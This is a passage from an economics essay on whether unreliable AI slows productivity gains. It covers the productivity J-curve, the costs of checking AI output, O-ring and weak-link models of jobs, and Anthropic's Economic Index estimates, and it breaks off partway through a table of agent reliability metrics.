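The firms are indistinguishable in the first two columns, because a disappointing technology also produces a dip. The later figures separate the first firm from the second, but not from the third. The first firm's loss in the first year was partly an accounting error, because the firm was building an asset, whereas the third firm's loss was real because its corrections created no asset. An economy full of firms like the third would also trace a J-curve, but the upturn would depend on AI developers and could come as soon as they released a dependable model.

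Stock prices are supposed to help, since investors should pay little for a redesign they expect to fail. But the method assumes that the market values companies correctly. If investors are too optimistic about AI, the method counts their excess optimism as hidden assets and overestimates true productivity. In the 2018 draft, the market value of a dollar of research and development varied considerably from year to year along with share prices in general. The economists also had no data on individual firms' software spending, so instead of estimating its multiplier, they tried several values, guided by a 2002 study that put the market value of a dollar of computer capital at about $12, with a standard error of about $4.

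Syverson correctly points out that persistently slow growth, even with AI in wide use, would not show that AI was having no effect. But this also means that slow national growth can't count as evidence against the J-curve for many years. Data on individual firms offer a quicker test.

### Do firms show the dip?

The best evidence so far comes from American factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to collect data on manufacturing plants in 2017 and 2021. They found that plants using AI for industrial work became less productive at first, with gains following in the medium term. According to an abstract of the paper on the Census Bureau's website, profits also fell in the short run.

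The researchers attribute the losses to the cost of adjusting, and "not just mismeasurement". Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers. In the original model, a firm that is building hidden assets only appears less productive, but a factory with half-finished goods piling up between machines really is producing less from its inputs. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that established firms face the most friction, which is the old-factory problem again.

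The later gains from adopting AI are less certain than the initial losses. Early adopters that survived those losses grew faster on average, but AI may not have been the cause. Suppose AI harms all ten plants that adopt it. Five close, and the other five, which had the best managers all along, recover and grow. The survivors' performance would still follow a J-curve, even though AI helped none of the plants. Early adopters may also have been unusually ambitious firms that would have grown quickly anyway.

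The study also does not settle whether reorganisation or error caused the losses. Half-finished goods accumulate both when managers rearrange a production line and when staff stop it to correct a machine's mistakes. The robots and the smaller workforce point more towards reorganisation. The study period ended before ChatGPT appeared, when few plants used AI extensively. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants reported any use of AI as of 2021. This factory AI did narrow jobs and needed sensors and robots around it. A chatbot needs much less equipment, so the productivity dip from adopting one might be shallower, but it makes a wider variety of mistakes.

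### Has AI reached the statistics?

American productivity growth has picked up, and economists disagree about why. The latest official figures appear strong. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. On 8 December, it raised the figure to 4.9% after a large upward revision to GDP growth, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

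Quarterly figures are volatile. An annual rate of 4.9% means that output per hour rose by about 1.2% in three months. Over the year to the third quarter it rose by 2.4%, close to the average since mid-2022. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* also reported growth at an annual rate of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025 and linked it to heavy business spending on AI, but the rise over the year was 1.9%. Revisions can also be large. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reduced its estimates of hours worked for six quarters without changing output, which raised average growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

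Erik Brynjolfsson sees the pickup as a sign that AI has begun to raise productivity. In a Financial Times article in February 2026, he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, roughly twice the average of the previous decade, and argued that the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. Syverson, who developed the J-curve with him, is more cautious. The acceleration began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT appeared and when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy. It also followed a burst of new businesses and job changes during the pandemic, which could have moved workers to better firms. Syverson therefore doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, but he thinks AI may be contributing now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts. Carollo and colleagues largely agree about the timing, and they think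 productivity growth may rise further as firms learn to use AI better.

The J-curve equation gives a reason to doubt the harvest reading. Measured growth overtakes true growth only when investment grows more slowly than the stock of capital, and spending on data centres was still surging in 2026. If investment by the firms that use AI is growing as fast, the statistics should still be understating AI's effect, and any gain AI has already made to measured productivity would come on top of a larger hidden one. But the firms that build data centres are mostly not the ones redesigning their work around AI, and there is no good measure of how quickly hidden investment by the firms doing that redesign is growing.

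Economists also have to rule out causes that raise output per hour without better technology. One is extra capital, like the bakery's second oven, so RAND, a research institute, considers total factor productivity the better guide to technical change. Syverson finds that total factor productivity has followed the same broad pattern as labour productivity since 2013, so extra capital is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

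Harder work could also explain a pickup in productivity. Employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026 while GDP grew quickly. AI could produce that combination, but so could a rise in demand that firms met by running their machines longer and asking more of their staff. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a series, developed by the economist John Fernald, that adjusts total factor productivity for this effect, using changes in the length of the working week to estimate how hard firms are using their workers and equipment. A pickup that remained after the adjustment would be better evidence of improved technology or organisation, though it would not show that AI was the cause. The adjustment also does not account for hidden investment, which the three J-curve economists corrected for after taking their official figures from Fernald's data.

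Differences between industries give more direct evidence about AI. Syverson compared each sector's rate of AI adoption in 2025 with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. Information, finance and professional services used AI most, and mining, construction, hotels and restaurants used it least. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors that used more AI, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Much of the weakness came from retail, whose contribution rose a great deal with little AI use. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance, but Syverson warns against dropping an inconvenient sector after seeing the result.

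His later period also starts three years before ChatGPT, so a sector that was already speeding up in 2020 counts in AI's favour. Official manufacturing figures suggest a similar unevenness. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a first estimate of only 0.3% growth in manufacturing, so that quarter's surge came almost entirely from other industries.

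## When is it worth giving a task to a system that makes mistakes?

National productivity figures reflect millions of small decisions about whether to give a task to a machine. Someone who gives a task to an AI saves the time it would have taken to do it, but spends time explaining the task, checking the result and redoing the work when the result is wrong. Some mistakes also get past the check and cause problems later. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) applies the simplest version of this comparison to spreadsheets, where an AI's rough draft adds value if prompting the AI and evaluating and fixing the draft take less time than building the spreadsheet from scratch.

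### The delegation rule

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. Instructing the AI takes 5 minutes, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time. A 10-minute check reliably shows whether the result is right, and if it is wrong, the person does the whole task by hand. The expected time is:

instruction + check + (chance of failure × time to redo) = 5 + 10 + (0.1 × 60) = 21 minutes

So the person saves 39 minutes on average. If the check takes 50 minutes, perhaps because the checker has to read every source the AI used, the expected time rises to 61 minutes and the person might as well have done the task alone. A better model would hardly help, because even an AI that never failed would take up 55 minutes of the person's time if they kept checking its work.

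The person could also skip the 10-minute check. The expected time is then 5 minutes plus a tenth of the harm from an undetected error, also measured in minutes of work. Skipping the check is worthwhile only if that harm is under 160 minutes. At 99% success, the limit rises to 1,060 minutes, or nearly 18 hours. In general, skipping is worthwhile if the harm is less than the checking time divided by the failure rate, plus the time to redo the task.

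| Success rate | Expected time with a 10-minute check | Expected time with a 50-minute check | Skipping the 10-minute check pays if an undetected error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21 minutes | 61 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 99% | 15.6 minutes | 55.6 minutes | 1,060 minutes |
| 99.9% | 15.1 minutes | 55.1 minutes | 10,060 minutes |

Higher reliability barely shortens a task that someone still checks, but it greatly widens the range of tasks that nobody needs to check. If an undetected error wastes 1,000 minutes, checking is the best choice at 90% success, and the task takes 21 minutes in all. At 99.9%, skipping the check is best, and the task takes 6 minutes, including the expected time lost to errors. Most of the improvement comes from dropping the check.

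A firm can drop the check safely only if it knows the success rate, which is hard to measure. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at a standard set of programming tasks. An agent's measured success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they looked at. If the firm keeps the check and the success rate is three points lower than it believes, the example task takes only about two minutes longer. The same error matters much more without a check. If a firm believes a tool is right 99% of the time and the true figure is 96%, skipping the check saves time only when an undetected error wastes less than 310 minutes, not 1,060.

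To be 95% confident that a tool fails less than 1% of the time, a firm has to check about 300 results and find no errors. For 0.1%, it has to check about 3,000, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes each. This testing is a complementary investment, whereas checking every result in routine use is a complementary task. Unlike a new factory layout, the measurement goes out of date whenever the firm changes its model or the kind of work it gives the tool.

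Real checks also miss some errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check, with more effort catching more errors. Suppose the 10-minute check in the example task catches four errors in five, and each one it misses loses 1,000 minutes. The expected time for the task then rises from 21 minutes to about 40. But if a person working alone got 5% of these tasks wrong, and each mistake also lost 1,000 minutes, doing the task by hand would take an expected 110 minutes, and the imperfectly checked AI would still be the better choice.

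The time needed to fix a failed draft is also uncertain. *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI models with professionals on realistic work tasks, uses nearly the same formula as the example. It adds an expert's review time to the model's running time, and assumes that the expert redoes the task whenever the model's version is not better than the expert's own. On that assumption, GPT-5 made experts only 1.12 times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recalculates the speedup for different fixing times and finds that it ranges from 1.12 times, if every failed draft needs a full redo, to 3.56 times, if fixing takes no time. Unless review gets faster or experts stop reviewing every output, even an instant, perfect model could not raise the speedup above about 3.7 times, because review alone takes 27% of the time the expert would need to do the work.

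### Long tasks and repeated tries

Long tasks give an AI more chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. At 99.9% per step, it is about 0.90. Cutting the failure rate per step to a tenth lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same overall chance of success, so improvements that look small at each step can rapidly lengthen time horizons.

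This calculation assumes that nobody fixes mistakes along the way. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step, but notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, does as well as one that is right 99.9% of the time. Frequent checks also help. If a perfect check comes only at the end of the 100 steps, and the agent starts over whenever it fails, it will need about 273 steps on average. If the check comes after every ten steps, and the agent repeats only the ten that failed, it will need about 111. It will also need about eleven checks instead of about three, so frequent checks work best when checking a short stretch is much quicker than checking the whole task.

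Researchers measure success over repeated tries in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that an AI succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If an AI succeeds 90% of the time and each try is independent, its pass@3 is 99.9% and its pass^3 is 72.9%. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where every customer needs a right answer. Pass@k suits work like programming, where unit tests (small programs that check other programs) can identify the attempt that worked.

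Retries therefore help when checking is quick. If tries are independent, the average number needed to get one correct answer is 1 divided by the success rate, as *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) explains. Suppose the AI in the 60-minute example succeeded only 25% of the time. Trying once and redoing failures by hand would take 60 minutes on average, which saves no time. Retrying until a result passed the 10-minute check would take 5 minutes of instruction and an average of four checks, or 45 minutes in total.

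In practice, repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. One agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, succeeded at least once on 54% of the 48 tasks in one group, and all three times on 31%. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been only about 1%. The agent was evidently dependable on some tasks and almost always failed on others. On another group of 18 tasks, it failed every attempt.

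The older model GPT-4o had a similar pattern. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), it completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single try and 25% of them on all eight of eight tries. If every try had independently had a 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. Retrying can fix a failure caused by bad luck but not one the AI makes consistently, so a user who could recognise the tasks it consistently gets wrong would save the effort of trying them.

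### Knowing where a tool fails

People often find that AI answers one question well and a similar-looking one badly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats this unevenness as an information problem, because users can look up a tool's average score but not its reliability on the task in front of them.

In his model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at some places on the line, which he calls knowledge points. Between two knowledge points, it estimates the answer from the answers at both. The right answer changes randomly along the line, so the estimate is worst halfway between them. If the two points are X apart, the expected squared error is zero at each point, X/4 in the middle and X/6 on average.

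Gans compares the knowledge points to pylons under a bridge whose planks sag more on longer spans. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But a walker covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who can tolerate an average span of 6 metres should refuse to cross, although the bridge looks safe by the engineer's average.

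The same effect determines who should adopt AI. Gans gives each user a tolerance for error, q, which is high when little is at stake or checking is easy. Using the AI on a task is worth 1 − (expected squared error)/q, and doing without it is worth 0. If knowledge points are scattered at random along the line, with λ per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap containing a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected squared error is a sixth of that, or 1/(3λ). A blind user, who has to rely on the AI for every task or for none, should adopt it only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

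Better models have more knowledge points, which lowers the threshold, but they are just as uneven. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 metre and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. Where a developer puts the next pylon matters more. One in the middle of an 8-metre span cuts the walker's average from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while one in the middle of a 2-metre span cuts it only to 6.6. The engineer's average, which counts every span equally, falls to 3.3 metres in both cases, so a benchmark that averages this way would give the two improvements the same score.

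A user who knows where a tool is reliable can use it for those tasks and avoid it for others. In Gans's model, this user always gains something, however poor the tool is on average. At the level of reliability where a user without this knowledge would only break even, his formula gives the informed user about a third of the value of an error-free tool.

The delegation rule leads to the same conclusion. Take 100 of the 60-minute tasks, and suppose the AI always gets 80 of them right and gets half of the other 20 wrong, so it is right 90% of the time overall. If errors would be serious and the user can't tell the two kinds of task apart, every result needs the 10-minute check, and the average time is 21 minutes. If the user can tell them apart, the 80 need only 5 minutes of instruction each. The other 20 take 45 minutes each on average, including checks and redoing, so the average for all 100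 is 13 minutes. A perfect AI that the user still felt obliged to check would take 15 minutes per task, so in this example knowing where the AI fails saves more time than eliminating its failures without the user knowing.

Users can learn where a tool fails by trying it, which Gans calls mastery. He finds that this is quick for narrow, repetitive work and slow for open-ended work, where experience with one task is little help in predicting failures on the next. Cautious users can also fall into what he calls an abstention trap. They stop giving the AI the kinds of task it once failed, so they don't find out when a new model can do them, and the improvement has no economic effect until someone tries again. By this argument, even a large improvement in models could take a while to reach firms whose habits formed around earlier ones.

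The model makes strong assumptions. The experienced gap is exactly twice the average gap only because Gans scatters knowledge points at random. The penalty would vanish if the points were evenly spaced, or if a benchmark sampled tasks in the proportions in which users meet them. Gans also assumes that users' tasks fall evenly along the line, but developers have reason to train models most heavily on what people ask most often. If they do, the typical question may fall in a shorter gap than average, and benchmarks made of rare, difficult problems could understate what most users experience. The argument for calibration holds without these assumptions, because it requires only that a tool's reliability varies and that users can find out where it is reliable. The model doesn't settle whether AI systems can supply that information themselves.

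### Human checking as the scarce input

Gans's users can often avoid checking by learning where it is unnecessary, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking to become the main limit on the whole economy. For every task, they compare the cost of having an AI do it with the cost of having a person verify the result. The first falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The second is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result is right, divided by the expert's experience. That time can be milliseconds for a compiler reporting a programming error, or years for an investor waiting to learn whether a start-up was a good bet.

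Firms automate a task when the AI costs less than a worker, and they can afford to verify the output when checking costs less than they have budgeted for it. Where both conditions hold, AI does the work safely. Where AI is cheap but checking is too expensive, the three economists see a "runaway risk zone", in which competition pushes firms to use the output unchecked. People keep the tasks that AI cannot yet do cheaply, whether or not those tasks are easy to verify.

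In Catalini and colleagues' model, only verified AI work adds to productive capacity, while unverified work uses resources and adds hidden risk. If people can afford to verify 40% of tasks, then at most 40% of AI's work counts, no matter how much computing power the economy adds. They expect the share that people can verify to shrink, because people learn to check work by doing the routine tasks that AI takes over. They cite Brynjolfsson and others, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fall is consistent with the start of this process, but any resulting shortage of experienced checkers would take years to appear.

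Much of the conclusion follows from the model's definitions. Catalini and colleagues count any check that a computer can do, such as a unit test, as execution, so verification needs a person by definition. When mathematicians write a proof in Lean, for example, checking it no longer counts as verification, which is the scarce category. How scarce verification becomes therefore depends on how quickly people turn expert judgement into tests, which the model does not estimate.

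The core model of Catalini and colleagues also gives too little weight to reliability. In it, unverified work adds nothing to output even if it is right 99.9% of the time, and its accuracy affects only how much damage it does. Under the delegation rule, by contrast, a firm can sensibly leave work unchecked when errors are rare and do little damage. Firms already accept much human work that nobody verifies, including most corporate strategy, whose results take years to appear. For such work, the useful comparison is between an unchecked AI and an unchecked person.

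Using AI to check AI would make verification cheap, but Catalini and colleagues argue that a checker trained on similar data will share the first system's blind spots. They also assume a large penalty for this without measuring it, though they have good reason to expect some penalty. If an AI makes errors in 10% of tasks and an independent checker misses a tenth of them, 1% of the results are wrong. If shared blind spots make the checker miss half of the errors, 5% are wrong, which is much worse but still better than no check. The damage Catalini and colleagues describe arises when firms believe the 1% figure and therefore drop their human checks.

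Wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power are set outside the core model. But a firm with more valuable AI output should be willing to spend more on verifying it, and legal liability can raise that spending further, as Catalini and colleagues themselves propose. They also count waiting time as if an expert were on duty throughout, but an insurer could spread the risk of slow-to-appear errors across thousands of tasks. These objections weaken the claim that checking must limit the whole economy, but better AI still saves little time on work that someone has to check slowly, as the 50-minute example shows.

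### Which tasks should go first

Adoption should come earliest where people can judge a result in seconds. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely used AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can check quickly. *ServImage* (2026), a benchmark built from real commercial image work, estimates that letting the best model try each job first, with human designers redoing only the failures, would save about 82% of the cost. That estimate counts only the model's fees and the designers' rework, so any time the client spends judging the images would reduce the saving.

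Work that a computer can check is also worth giving to AI early, even at low success rates, because the AI can keep trying without using anyone's time. This is especially true when no person can do the task. A mathematician who has failed to prove a theorem loses little by asking a system that succeeds once in a thousand tries, provided a program can check each attempt.

Firms can also use AI early for rough drafts whose errors are easy to fix. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments* gives the example of writing proposals for contracts, and contrasts it with large financial planning models, where a hidden error can be very expensive and a reviewer has to understand the whole structure to find it. The paper adds that a draft could still save money if it let a less skilled, lower-paid employee do the work. This helps only if the same employee can also check the draft, since otherwise the firm still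 needs an expert's time.

Very short tasks may never be worth delegating one at a time, because spending five minutes explaining a six-minute job saves at most one minute. They become worth delegating when one instruction covers hundreds of them, or when the AI already has the context it needs. Building that context is the kind of reorganisation that slowed electricity's economic impact, and it can hold back AI adoption even where errors do not.

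The rule predicts late adoption where checking takes nearly as long as the work, or where mistakes are harmful and slow to appear, as in court filings, medical decisions and long-term investments. But this prediction holds only for people who bear the harm from their own mistakes. If a firm bears a tenth of the harm from an undetected error and its customers bear the rest, then at 90% success it gains by skipping the 10-minute check until the total harm reaches 1,600 minutes per error, ten times the limit if it bore all the harm itself. Where others bear most of the harm, AI may spread early and its errors may hurt them later.

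## How does one unreliable step limit a whole job or economy?

The delegation rule prices one task at a time, but most jobs consist of complementary tasks, like the four steps of paying an invoice.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, a 1993 article by the economist Michael Kremer, models jobs in which a mistake at one step wastes the work done at the others. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although nearly everything else on board was working. Kremer's model multiplies the quality of every step. If a job has ten steps that each go right 95% of the time, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result, the job succeeds 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the time. If one step falls to 50%, the job succeeds only 32% of the time, even though the average quality of the ten steps falls only from 95% to 90.5%. The same arithmetic applies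 to an agent's chance of finishing a long task, but in a job, different people and machines may do the steps. Alex Imas illustrates the problem in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* with a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe.

An unreliable step lowers a job's success rate most when the other steps are reliable, because the steps' success rates multiply. Suppose an AI that succeeds 90% of the time replaces a person who succeeds 95% of the time at one step of a ten-step job. If the other nine steps each succeed 99% of the time, the job's success rate falls by about 4.6 percentage points. If they each succeed only 80% of the time, it falls by about 0.7 points, because most of the jobs would have failed anyway. A careful firm therefore has more to lose from a fallible tool than a sloppy firm does, though it may also be better at catching the tool's mistakes.

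*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who argued in 2015 that when technology makes some links in a production chain more reliable, the remaining human links become more valuable.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over some steps has more time for the rest. Suppose a consultant spends ten hours on each of a report's four parts and does each to a quality of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The report's quality is the product of the four, or 0.41. Suppose instead that an AI writes one part to a quality of only 0.7, and the consultant spreads the 40 hours over the other three. If that raises each of those to 0.9, the report's quality is 0.51. A manager who compared the consultant with the AI on that part alone would have given it to the consultant and got a worse report.

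The gain depends on the extra time improving the consultant's work. If the consultant's three parts stayed at 0.8, the report's quality would fall to 0.36. When the extra time does help, Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' income, because the steps people still do matter more. They therefore think forecasts based only on the share of a job's tasks AI could do will overstate how many workers it displaces. They also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together or none, even when AI is improving smoothly.

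*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason for such jumps. In its model, AI can carry out a run of neighbouring steps, a "chain", with no person in between. Suppose a process has five steps of ten minutes each, and a person needs eight minutes to review each unbroken stretch of AI work. An AI that can do every step except the third saves 40 minutes of work but leaves two stretches to review, for a net saving of 24 minutes. If it can also do the third step, there is only one stretch to review and the net saving rises to 42 minutes. Automating that ten-minute step therefore saves another 18 minutes. The jump would be smaller if longer stretches took longer to review, as they often do.

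### Weak links

A step can also limit a job by staying slow. Suppose a doctor spends four hours a day seeing patients and four hours writing notes, and every visit needs notes. If AI wrote perfect notes instantly, the doctor could spend all eight hours with patients and see twice as many, but no more than that, because each visit would still take as long as before. If notes had taken 80% of the day, the limit would be five times as many patients.

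An unreliable step becomes slow when somebody has to check it. If the doctor spends an hour a day correcting the AI's notes, work that used to take eight hours takes five, so the doctor can see 60% more patients instead of 100% more.

Economists call an essential task that limits a whole job or economy a weak link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

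The doctor's ceiling assumes that nothing can replace a visit. In practice, a clinic might answer some patients in writing, and would probably do so more often if AI made writing very cheap. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how much the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative cost changes. If written advice becomes 1% cheaper relative to visits, and clinics respond by using 0.5% more of it relative to visits, the elasticity is 0.5.

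When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the tasks are complements, and output has a ceiling however fast some of them become. As a task gets cheaper, its share of spending falls, because people don't buy enough extra of it to make up for the lower price. At exactly one, the shares stay constant, and speeding up a single task without limit would raise output without limit. Above one, fast tasks can largely replace slow ones, so the slow ones limit output much less.

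Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely good at some share of the economy's tasks:

output after ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to those tasks and σ is the elasticity, which must be below one. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so at an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. The economists estimate that work people could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of GDP. Making all of that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, raise it by half at 0.5, and more than triple it at 0.75.

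The formula holds the rest of the economy fixed, so it assumes the displaced office workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, they would raise output of that work by half, and at an elasticity of 0.3 GDP would rise by nearly 80%. Few accountants could quickly become electricians, so the formula's smaller figure is probably closer in the short run and the larger one in the long run.

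Jones and Tonetti choose a low elasticity of substitution between tasks for two reasons. First, studies of how easily capital can replace labour mostly find values below one, and in Jones and Tonetti's model the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. Second, computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below one predicts such a fall. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes 0.5 but notes that published estimates range from below one to above one.

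### Putting a price on errors and slow tasks

Anthropic (2026) estimated the effect of both limits in its January *Economic Index* report. The company sampled one week of Claude use in November 2025, taking a million conversations from its chat service and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person alone and how long it would take with AI. The estimated speedup was about nine times for chat requests that took a high-school education to understand and twelve times for those that took a college degree.

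To estimate the effect of these speedups on national productivity, Anthropic used Hulten's theorem, under which an economy's gain is roughly the sum of the savings on each task, weighted by spending on that task. It weighted the logarithm of each speedup by the task's share of wages and summed the results, counting tasks that rarely or never appeared in the data as no gain. It then assumed that this one-off improvement would arrive over ten years, along with the extra capital that higher productivity would attract. This gave an estimate of 1.8 percentage points of extra American labour productivity growth a year, which compounds to nearly 20% over the decade.

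To account for errors, Anthropic asked Claude whether each task had succeeded and multiplied the task's gain by its success rate. Claude judged 67% of the chats and 49% of the API records successful. To account for complementary tasks, Anthropic assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 among the tasks within each occupation. At that value, its formula reduces to the arithmetic in the doctor example, where output is multiplied by the time the work took before AI divided by the time it takes now.

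The table compares Anthropic's results with an example job in which AI does half the work ten times as fast and succeeds 67% of the time.

| Allowance made for | Example job: output compared with before | Chat: extra growth, points a year | API: extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.2 times | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Errors | 2.2 times | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Complementary tasks | 1.8 times | 0.9 | 0.7 |
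| Both | 1.6 times | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Anthropic gives a range of 0.7 to 0.9. The API is at the lower end because businesses use it for a narrower set of tasks, so more of each job stays slow.

In the chat data, errors alone remove 0.6 points and complementary tasks alone remove 0.9, but together they remove only 1.0. The doctor's day shows why. An AI that writes notes ten times as fast cuts four hours of writing to 24 minutes. Weighting that speedup by a 67% success rate makes the AI effectively 4.7 times as fast, so the notes take 51 minutes. Seeing patients takes four hours either way. Errors therefore lengthen the day's work from 4 hours 24 minutes to 4 hours 51 minutes, or by about a tenth. In a job where faster writing could make up for fewer visits, they would reduce output by about a third.

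On these figures, the effect of errors varies greatly with how much tasks depend on one another. Perfect reliability at the tasks AI already does would add 0.6 to 0.8 points a year if fast work could readily replace slow work, but only about 0.1 if it could not.

### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic's allowance for unreliability counts an error only as a lost saving, so even an AI that usually fails raises productivity a little. But in an O-ring job, an unreliable AI can lower productivity. If an AI instantly does a step that takes a fifth of a worker's time, the worker has time for 25% more output. If the worker got that step right 98% of the time, the AI gets it right 75% of the time, and nobody notices the mistakes until they have ruined the product, good output still falls by about 4%. People usually notice some mistakes, but they then spend time checking and redoing work, and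 Anthropic's allowance has no separate term for that time.

The success rates are rough. Anthropic compared Claude's verdicts with a human researcher's on a small set of chats and calls its measures "directionally accurate". The API records are single exchanges, some from the middle of a longer session, so part of the gap between 49% and 67% may come from judging unfinished work. If users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rate on everything they might have asked is lower than the measured one. In the next edition of the index, in March, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to get a successful answer. Some of what the January calculation counts as the AI's unreliability may therefore be users' inexperience, which training can reduce.

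The choice of which tasks to count affects the answer more than either allowance. Anthropic included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, a cut-off it chose to match its earlier estimate of 1.8 points. If it had included tasks that appeared as few as 15 times, the figure would have been about 5 points. Other economists who used Hulten's theorem reached much lower numbers. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7.

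The allowance for complementary tasks could be too harsh because it keeps workers' hours on each task fixed. If they moved freed time to the slow tasks, output in the example job would rise to 2.3 times its old level at the same elasticity, not 1.8. The allowance could also be too lenient because Anthropic applied the low elasticity only within occupations, so the estimate counts the full productivity gain of a lawyer who drafts faster but still waits for the same judge. With an elasticity of 1.5, the estimate rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

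The conversations also came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's summary, and predate Opus 4.5. Models have improved for a year since then, so the success rates are out of date, but the arithmetic linking the two allowances has not changed. Anthropic assumed that the gain would take ten years, so its figures estimate how large the gain might be but give no evidence about how long it will be delayed.

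### Better at old steps, or able to do new ones

More reliable models could also take over tasks that people now do themselves, a gain we miss if we assume a fixed list of tasks. In the doctor's case, perfect notes would save 27 minutes a day, while an AI trustworthy enough to handle a quarter of the visits would save an hour.

History suggests that automating new tasks matters more than improving machines at tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti asked how much American productivity would have grown between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had never taken on any task that people still did in 1950. They estimate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. The number is rough, because they measured how much work machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT's research tool. With a lower elasticity of 0.1, the loss falls to 57%. Most of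 the growth would have disappeared under either estimate, because the weakest of the surrounding tasks soon limit what a better machine can add. Jones and Tonetti give the same reason for doubting that AI will make growth explode soon.

Newer estimates from Anthropic's own research institute allow for AI spreading to more tasks over time. Korinek and colleagues, writing in September 2026, describe three scenarios, without assigning them probabilities, in which American GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks, people use it in 40% of the cases where they could, and each use makes the work about 57% more productive. To a first approximation, total factor productivity is about 3% higher, and most of the rest of the rise in GDP comes from extra capital.

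The model has no separate input for errors. Unreliability could appear in it as a smaller gain from each use or as less frequent use, but slow reorganisation could also keep use low. Total factor productivity rises by about 2.2% instead of 3.2% if either the gain per use falls by a third (in logarithms) or use falls from 40% of cases to 27%. Researchers therefore can't separate unreliability from slow reorganisation using national totals, but they could if they measured each of the model's three inputs in firms.

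## How reliable is AI now, and how fast is it improving?

Anthropic's figures show how often its model finished a task, but a firm that wants to stop checking the model's work also needs to know whether the model would succeed at the same task tomorrow, whether it can tell when it is probably wrong, and how much damage its failures do. Most benchmarks report only an average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures these other aspects of reliability with twelve metrics, grouped under four headings from aviation, nuclear power and car safety, where engineers have to show how a system fails as well as how often.

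| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Same outcome; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar time and cost |
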